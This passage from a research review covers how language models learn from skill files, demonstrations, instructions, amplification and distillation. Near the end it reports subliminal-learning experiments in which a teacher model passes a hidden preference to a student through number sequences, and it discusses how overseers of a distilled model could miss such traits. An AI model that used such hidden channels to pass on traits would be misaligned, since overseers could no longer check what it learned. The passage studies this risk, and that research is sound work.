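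The researchers also warned three of the models that the estimate had a 10% chance of being wrong. For an ideal learner, the warning cuts the value of the description from about 35 demonstrations to five. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal learner when they used reasoning, but without it the description was worth only about one demonstration to them.

Reasoning may have helped so much because the task has a formula. An instruction like "make it sound friendly" gives a model nothing to calculate and no information about how precise or reliable the instruction is.

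### Records of past runs and skill files

An agent that has finished a task can leave a record of everything it did, which is a demonstration. It can also write a skill file, which is a document of procedures that another agent loads before starting a task. Skill files sometimes include scripts and examples.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two runs by a household agent. In one, the agent looks in two drawers, then at a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In the other, it tries two shelves and two drawers, and takes a mug. The same procedure covers both runs. The agent goes to each place in turn, opens it if it opens, looks for the object, and takes it when found. The method is meant for tasks like this one, with a limited number of situations and predictable results for every action.

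The procedure is shorter than either record and more useful to an agent looking for a pair of glasses. But whoever writes it decides which details to leave out, and may leave out an important one.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro on computer tasks with no help, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, or with a skill file written from the same runs. In 528 matched comparisons, the agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with no help, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skill file.

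Agents with skill files scored about six points higher than agents with records, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.4. Agents with records ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for those with skill files, apparently because the records were full of dead ends. In 10% of cases, agents with skill files ignored the advice or applied it where it did not fit.

Skill files differed in quality much more than the averages suggest. Agents given files written from five successful runs scored 11 to 29 points higher than agents given no help, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. With files written from five failed runs, every agent did worse than with no help on every set of tasks. People can learn from incorrect worked examples if somebody explains the mistake, but a writer who has seen only failures may not know what would have worked. The agents also seem to have attempted the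 same tasks that the runs came from, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) did use new tasks. They wrote skill files from 200 spreadsheet problems and tested them on other spreadsheet problems and on questions about tables. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion and 35 billion parameters, averaged 18.2 out of 100 with no file, 19.2 with a file that a model wrote from its general knowledge, and 26.9 with one written by people at Anthropic. When the larger model revised its own file using the records of its runs, the average rose to 37.9. Experience of the task therefore added a great deal that the model had not written down from general knowledge.

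The human-written file raised the larger model's score on one spreadsheet test from 27.7% to 48.3%, but lowered the smaller model's from 19.0% to 9.7%. Among people, unnecessary guidance tends to hurt experts, but here the weaker model's score fell.

Ni and colleagues split the writing among separate model instances. Each read one run and proposed a change to the file, and other instances merged the proposals in batches. In a comparison that used only failed runs, the larger model scored 65.8% with the merged file and 61.8% with a file that a model had updated after each run in turn. Merging took about three minutes, while updating after each run took an hour. For the smaller model, neither method was clearly better. The result bears on factored cognition because it shows that workers who each see one example can jointly write a useful description, at least if each can read a whole run.

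It is hard to know whether a written description is complete. In *MIND-Skill*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose giving the description to a second agent that has not seen the original run, then comparing what the two agents did. If the second agent misses a step, that suggests a gap in the description. However, a capable agent may fill a gap from its own knowledge, so a match does not prove that the description is complete.

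Under their method, a good skill file should also leave out whatever an agent could infer from the task and any detail that applies only to the original case. The rest is mostly advice that is hard to guess without having tried the task, such as to keep requesting pages of results until one comes back empty. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, like the advice to keep the laser's wire short.

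### Notes from a stronger model

In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve four kinds of puzzle and write notes on its methods for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Each note began with a line about when to use it. Haiku chose notes by reading only those lines, then answered with the full text of the chosen notes in view. It attempted each of the 119 test problems five times.

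With the notes, Haiku's score rose from 59% to 71% on working out the pieces of a cut-up shape, and from 50% to 68% on matching the columns of two tables. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, scored 65% on the shapes without notes. The notes did not help Haiku sort words into hidden groups or solve competition mathematics problems.

Opus's lead over Haiku did not predict where its notes would help. On the table problems, Haiku had been stopping early, matching an average of 2.2 columns when the correct answers averaged 3.2. With the notes, it matched 3.2. On the word puzzles, the most popular note was to look for a hidden word that the others had in common, which Haiku already did in 87% of its answers. The mathematics notes described techniques that few of the test problems needed. To help, a note therefore had to supply a step that Haiku would otherwise have missed and that came up often.

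Examples may have contributed to these gains. When Opus reviewed the notes and removed 30% of them, mostly as duplicates, Haiku's average gain fell from 7.1 points to 3.9. Among the notes about shapes, 38% of the deleted duplicates contained a concrete example, compared with 16% of the notes that Opus kept. Ozdayi and Wadhwa suspect that a weaker model needs the example to carry out the method. However, the drop on shapes alone could be due to chance. They did not give Haiku solved problems instead of notes, so the study cannot show which works better.

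### How general to make the advice

In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of written advice. They began with 832 programming problems that the model Kimi K2.6 had failed five times in a row. For each problem, a model studied the failures and the correct fix, then wrote either a hint about that bug or a general strategy for investigating similar problems.

The hints worked better than the strategies on the problems the hints came from. In five more attempts at each problem, Kimi solved 352 with hints, 218 with strategies and 119 with no advice.

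The researchers then gave Kimi advice written for a different problem in the same repository, a project's collection of code. Kimi solved 59.3% as many problems with a borrowed strategy as with one written for the problem. The figure for hints was only 20.8%, and borrowed strategies also led to more solutions in total. The comparison had no group without advice, so some of these solutions might have come from simply trying again. The percentages therefore probably overstate the benefit of borrowed advice, which may be close to zero for hints.

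Kimi also had an easier task than Gick and Holyoak's students who got no hint, because the researchers had already chosen a strategy for Kimi to use.

### Examples and instructions in translation

The most direct comparison of instructions with examples comes from translation. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had models translate 504 English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it suited its purpose. Gemma 3 12B's translations averaged 74.2 with three fixed examples, 77.1 with five examples of similar sentences and 85.4 with an instruction about the purpose.

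One of the sentences was "I am glad that you agree". Without an instruction, the larger, 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma translated it into stiff French with the formal *vous*. When the researchers told it that the sentence was a sarcastic message between two female friends, it translated it as "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement."

The instruction did better partly because it contained facts that the examples lacked. A program had chosen the five examples for their similar meaning, and they could not show that the speaker was being sarcastic. Five earlier messages between the same two friends, with good French translations, would have made a fairer test. The instruction prompts also included three examples of their own, and the judge could see the instruction when scoring.

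Examples were safer than instructions for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, in two of the languages. With instructions, it failed completely on 45.5% of the Javanese sentences, often by writing in another language, compared with 7% without instructions.

Demonstrations should convey style and taste better than written instructions do, because a writer can supply pages of her prose without being able to explain what makes it hers. These experiments did not test that, since they mostly used tasks with a correct answer or a purpose that somebody had already put into words.

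### Teaching a skill or calling one up

A message can improve a model's work without teaching it a skill, if the model already had the skill and only needed a reason to use it. This seems to explain several of these results. In the translation study, the model could already write the way friends talk, and most of the benefit came from facts about the situation, such as that two friends were talking, rather than from directions such as "use an informal tone".

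Gemma 3 27B translated sentences slightly worse than usual when it was given the whole paragraph. But when it first worked out the audience and tone from the paragraph itself and wrote them in a short note to use as an instruction, it got 71% of the benefit of an instruction that a person had checked.

Jiang and colleagues had a model judge how each skill file had helped. It judged that the file had mainly given the agent an order of steps or a list of checks in 65.7% of cases, and had supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. These are one model's judgments from reading records, and a new order of steps can itself be worth learning.

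A very large improvement can also mean that the model already had the skill. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, one skill file written from spreadsheet work raised the larger model's score on questions about tables by 58 points, to 81%. Probably the model could already answer most of the questions but had been mishandling the files, since spreadsheet advice is unlikely to have taught it to understand tables.

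Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer a theory of how examples call up a skill. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model trained on a lot of computer code may take "revert" to mean "undo". Suppose the word makes undoing seem 1,000 times as likely as replying, and each example is four times as likely if the task is replying. After five examples, the two tasks seem about equally likely, and after ten, replying seems about 1,000 times as likely as undoing.

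However, if the model initially assigns a task zero probability, no number of examples can help, because each example only multiplies that probability. In this theory, examples can only select a task that the model already knows. The model can still do a new task as a series of familiar ones, as in factored cognition, but errors add up across the steps. This limit follows from how the theory represents learning, and real models may not be bound by it.

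Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of language models in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed a fruit on each square of a grid and showed a model only the list of fruits along a random walk between neighbouring squares. From a few pairs of fruits, the model had to infer that the task was to move two squares to the right, then apply this rule to another fruit. It did this better after seeing complete demonstrations in which the fruits were arranged differently.

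The researchers could reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity equally well whether it had seen no demonstrations or 32. When they disrupted this internal map of the grid, the model's answers got worse by a larger amount if it had seen demonstrations. So the demonstrations had made the model use the map but had not improved it. They may still have taught the model what to do with a map of this kind.

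Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, allows a better test of teaching because models are very unlikely to have learned it in training. Researchers found that a model could translate some Kalamang when given a grammar book in its prompt. Seth Aycock and his colleagues then tested the book's explanations and its translated sentences separately. They reported in 2024 that almost all the improvement came from the translated sentences, which served as demonstrations.

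A worker who already knows German could manage with one line about contractions, but a worker without German would need far more example sentences than fit into 400 characters.

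## Distilling the work of many into one model

A character limit restricts only what a worker reads during a task. A model can learn from any number of German sentences beforehand and start work already knowing the language. Christiano's plan relied on this earlier learning. A group of workers would answer questions slowly by dividing them up, and one model would then learn to give the same answers by itself. Researchers call this second step distillation, training one model to reproduce the outputs of a larger or slower system.

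### The amplification loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, combined the two steps in a loop. They write H for a human overseer and X for the model in training. Amplification means letting H consult several copies of X, so that together they can answer questions too hard for either alone. The loop works like this:

1. H receives a question, asks X a sub-question that would help, and reads the answer. After several sub-questions, H answers the original question. The system records every step.
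2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system keeps only the questions and their final answers.
4. X trains on these pairs. The improved X then helps with the next questions in steps 1 and 3.

In practice, all four steps run at the same time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method more briefly as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

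X begins by answering at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help from X. X learns those answers and can then help H answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next.

One of the problems in the 2018 paper amounts to following a parcel. Each of 64 people has one fixed person they pass parcels to, and no two people pass to the same person. The question might be who has person 1's parcel after 13 passes. H can look up only one pass at a time, so H asks X who has the parcel after six passes, asks who would have it six passes after that, and looks up the last pass. If σ stands for one pass and *x* for the person who starts with the parcel, this is σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*))).

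H can follow two or three passes without help. Once X has learned to do that, H and X can follow four to seven together. In the next rounds they reach 15, 31 and 63 passes, although H never does more than a few steps for any question.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems of this kind, including finding the shortest route through a network. X learned almost as fast as the same kind of model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

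The loop consulted the overseer between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar reduction in the overseer's work on realistic tasks, because dividing up a question is easier than answering it without help.

No humans took part, however. The overseer was a hand-written program that already contained a correct way to divide each problem. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real questions. The models were also small and learned only these puzzles, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

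Mistakes can build up in such a loop because each harder answer depends on several easier ones. Suppose X correctly answers 99% of questions about two or three passes. If every later answer needs two correct sub-answers, and nothing else goes wrong, accuracy falls to about 85% on questions about 32 to 63 passes. In practice, X did better than this on some problems and could also fail in other ways, but it was always less accurate than the system it was imitating.

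### Examples that nobody has to read

Training on a question and its answer changes the weights slightly to make the recorded answer more likely. The trainee chick sexer's two weights changed in much the same way, but a language model has millions or billions. If *doch* softens an invitation in thousands of sentences, those sentences push the weights in similar directions, while the peculiarities of any one sentence have much less effect.

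Nobody has to notice what the sentences have in common or pick the right one for a new task. Picking the right one was the hard part when workers sent one another examples. The sentences can also keep all the context that a short message would leave out.

X doesn't have to divide a question the way the workers did. A group might translate a sentence by looking at two words at a time, while X reads the whole sentence and learns only to match the group's final version. Christiano and colleagues thought X might find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which they considered important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient.

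### Where a missing skill could come from

Distillation can make a group's skill faster and cheaper to use, but it doesn't add a skill the group lacks. Workers with no feel for *doch* might translate *Komm doch mal vorbei* as "But come past once". A model that learns from their answers will produce the same clumsy sentence faster, and training it on more answers from the same workers won't fix the mistake.

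Christiano's answer to the translation problem was that the group could learn to make good use of outside information, including human expertise, and then distil the result. The workers might decide to collect a million published translations and train a model on them, so the knowledge of German that they lack would come from the translations.

Wei Dai asks in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* what the workers would then contribute. If they can only follow literal instructions, someone could train a model directly on the translations.

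In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that the group would represent facts as large trees of messages. A model would work with compressed versions of these trees, which an overseer could unpack to check the model's work. Wei Dai then asked whether a finished translator would still be as opaque as one trained in the ordinary way. Christiano's trees would keep the group's stated facts readable, but they would help less with the feel for *doch*, which nobody has put into messages.

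Wei Dai also objected that if workers who read very little follow explicit instructions without using their own judgment, they are "human transistors", and a computer could follow the instructions instead. Christiano answered that even people who read only small inputs can do more than a hand-written program. He thought it was more important that amplification could turn an extremely slow procedure into a fast model. This gain in speed is a good reason to distil a procedure that works, but the argument assumes that the workers have such a procedure.

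The difficulty with small pieces also remains. Workers who know no German could check that each translation came from a reputable publisher, but they couldn't tell whether the translator had got the tone right.

### Learning the prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed learning the prior, a way for people to control what a model learns from outside data. People judge sets of notes by how plausible they are and how well they explain the data, then use the best notes to answer new questions. A model trains on those answers.

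For our translator, the data would be German sentences *x*ᵢ with published translations *y*ᵢ. The best notes *z* are those that maximise

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

The first term is how plausible the notes are before anyone looks at the data. The second term is high if people who have read the notes would have expected the published translations.

Suppose people initially think a simple note, "*doch* means 'but'", is 100 times as plausible as a longer one that distinguishes invitations, statements and replies, but each published translation is twice as likely given the longer note. After five sentences, the translations favour the longer note by a factor of only 32, so the simple note is still more plausible overall. After 20, they favour the longer note by a factor of about a million, making it roughly 10,000 times as plausible overall.

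Learning the prior is meant for new questions that differ from the old data. A network trained only on published novels might handle a client's text messages in a way nobody intended. With this method, people decide how the notes apply to text messages, and the model trains on examples of their decisions.

Notes that captured everything a large network can learn would be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano considered having another model store the notes and produce any word on request, so that people and their assistants could consult the parts they needed.

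He later had doubts about the proposal. To compete with an ordinary network, the notes would have to contain about as much information as its weights, and he suspected that they might end up looking a lot like weights. People would then have as much trouble reading them as reading the weights. He worried that he had only restated the original problem.

Christiano then focused on an easier version, in which a person has plenty of time to study notes that are as long as the network's weights. He expected a solution to extend easily to people with limited time. But a person with plenty of time is hardly a bounded worker, and even this version needed notes that people could reason about.

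### The same examples in a prompt or in the weights

Researchers can put the same examples in a model's prompt or train the model on them, which is often called fine-tuning when the model has already been trained on other data. The two methods can produce quite different results.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used invented facts so that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have known them already. The model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, always with her name first. The test then gave the title first and asked the model to choose the director's name.

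With all the facts in its prompt, the model answered almost every question correctly. After it was fine-tuned on those facts, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing among the four names offered. It always chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

The researchers largely removed this weakness by putting the facts in a model's prompt, having it write out reversals and other conclusions, and adding these to the training data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as one with the facts in its prompt, and better in some other tests. As in the amplification loop, a model first worked something out with help and then trained on the result.

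These experiments mostly tested facts, but a feel for *doch* is more like knowing a grammar. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models strings of symbols from artificial grammars more complex than those in the psychology experiments. They then checked whether each model gave legal strings a higher probability than strings with a single illegal change.

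Scores ranged from 0.5, for guessing, to 1. With about 512 training strings, fine-tuned models of every family scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for different families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning usually scored higher even when both methods used the same number of strings, though a few models did nearly as well with the strings in their prompts.

When the researchers altered the grammar's rules after the models had learned it, neither method had an advantage, and both did well only on the grammar closest to the original. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may make better use of a prompt.

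Together, these results suggest training a model on patterns it will need repeatedly and putting facts it has to reason about in the prompt. That would mean training a translator model on many uses of *doch* and putting the client's dislike of contractions in the prompt. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this division is only a guess.

*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) describes context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt contained some extra text, even when it doesn't. An agent could learn the procedures in a skill file this way and no longer need to load the file.

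### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model can learn from solutions written by a teacher model, as a pupil learns from worked examples. It can also make its own attempt and get feedback from the teacher, which is more like coaching. In the usual version of this, called on-policy distillation, the teacher computes the probabilities of possible next words at each point in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

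*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compared the two methods on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average score was 73% for students trained on the teacher's solutions and 72% for those trained on their own attempts. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, the coached students' accuracy was 10% to 15% higher, but this advantage did not reliably last after further training on a harder task.

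The way training measured the gap between student and teacher often mattered more. If *T*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a word or phrase *v*, the two usual measures are

- forward KL: Σ *T*(*v*) log [*T*(*v*)/*S*(*v*)]
- reverse KL: Σ *S*(*v*) log [*S*(*v*)/*T*(*v*)]

Suppose the teacher gives "drop by" and "come over" a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL is then 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. Forward KL heavily penalises the student for giving "come over" too little probability, while reverse KL penalises it less for concentrating on one of the teacher's phrases.

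Students scored between 71% and 73% with forward KL, whichever method they used, but between 35% and 72% with reverse KL. This may help explain why researchers disagree about coaching. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), for instance, reports that training on a teacher's outputs did substantially worse. Piskorz and colleagues argue that such comparisons often change several things at once. Their own students were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

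Correcting a student model one word at a time may never show it how to recover from a mistake. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher takes over partway through the student's attempt and writes a longer continuation. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the average success rate by 13.4 points over the usual method.

The usual method can fail badly when the student's attempt is already wrong. An algebra student solving *a*/*c* + *b* = *d* might write *a* + *b* = *cd*. A human tutor would go back to that line. A teacher model that only has to predict what comes next may instead continue with *a* = *cd* − *b*, which follows correctly from the mistake, so the student learns to finish the wrong solution more confidently.

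Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, suspect that this happened when they trained students on 904 mathematics problems chosen because the student often failed them. Students scored lower after training in all eight set-ups that the researchers counted. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078. But most of the set-ups used the same test of only 30 problems, so the results are less independent than this calculation assumes. With easier problems and a weaker student, the same training raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%.

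Hard problems may be only part of the explanation. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that students could benefit from a teacher that had solved none of the training problems, if it had received additional training of its own. A teacher trained the same way as the student helped little, even when it had solved all of them. Yang and colleagues mostly used a larger teacher from the student's own model family, which may have had little new to teach.

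### Traits hidden in the training data

If a teacher can help a student without solving any problems, its outputs must contain something useful besides correct answers. They can also pass on unwanted traits. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish, and in most of their set-ups the student began to answer in Spanish too. Anyone reading that training data would have seen the Spanish, but some traits are much harder to spot.

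In 2025, Alex Cloud and his colleagues reported that a model could pass on a liking for an animal through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with some changes. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves, for example, and had it continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489. They kept only answers made up of numbers in the right format, then trained a student model on 10,000 of them.

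Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers in one version of the experiment and 97.9% in another. The training data did not contain the word "wolf". The researchers counted only answers that contained the target word, which excluded near matches such as "wolverine".

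The effect was fragile. The 50.4% figure came from a test that began with the same standard introduction as the training data, which identified the student as Qwen, a model created by Alibaba Cloud. Without that introduction, the figure was 12.9%. For the 97.9% figure, the introduction identified the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all, and neither did any of the preferences tested on the model Llama 3.1.

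How strongly the student picked up the preference also depended on the training method. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a LoRA addition of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The preference passed on best at an intermediate rank and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights.

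The teacher and student in these experiments started as the same model, so the results are poor evidence that a trait would pass between unrelated models. In the amplification loop, though, X trains on answers that earlier versions of X helped to produce. Engineers who checked every answer might still miss a trait that the answers passed on.

### A skill the overseer cannot read

Ought wanted workers to write down their reasoning so that others could inspect it, but much of that visibility is lost in distillation. The loop keeps a record of how H divided some of the questions, but Christiano and colleagues note that X will generally not follow the same procedure. The records also show only one level of division, because X answered the sub-questions and may not have divided them at all.

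A model's weights are no substitute for a written explanation. One of the student models in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments had about a billion weights. An overseer reading one per second would need almost 32 years to read them all, and would be unlikely to find a number that represented the friendly tone of *doch*.

She can still test the model on new sentences, or divide a question herself and compare her answer with the model's. If they agree, she has some reason to trust the model on similar questions, but she won't know how it reached its answer or whether it will treat an unfamiliar sentence the same way.
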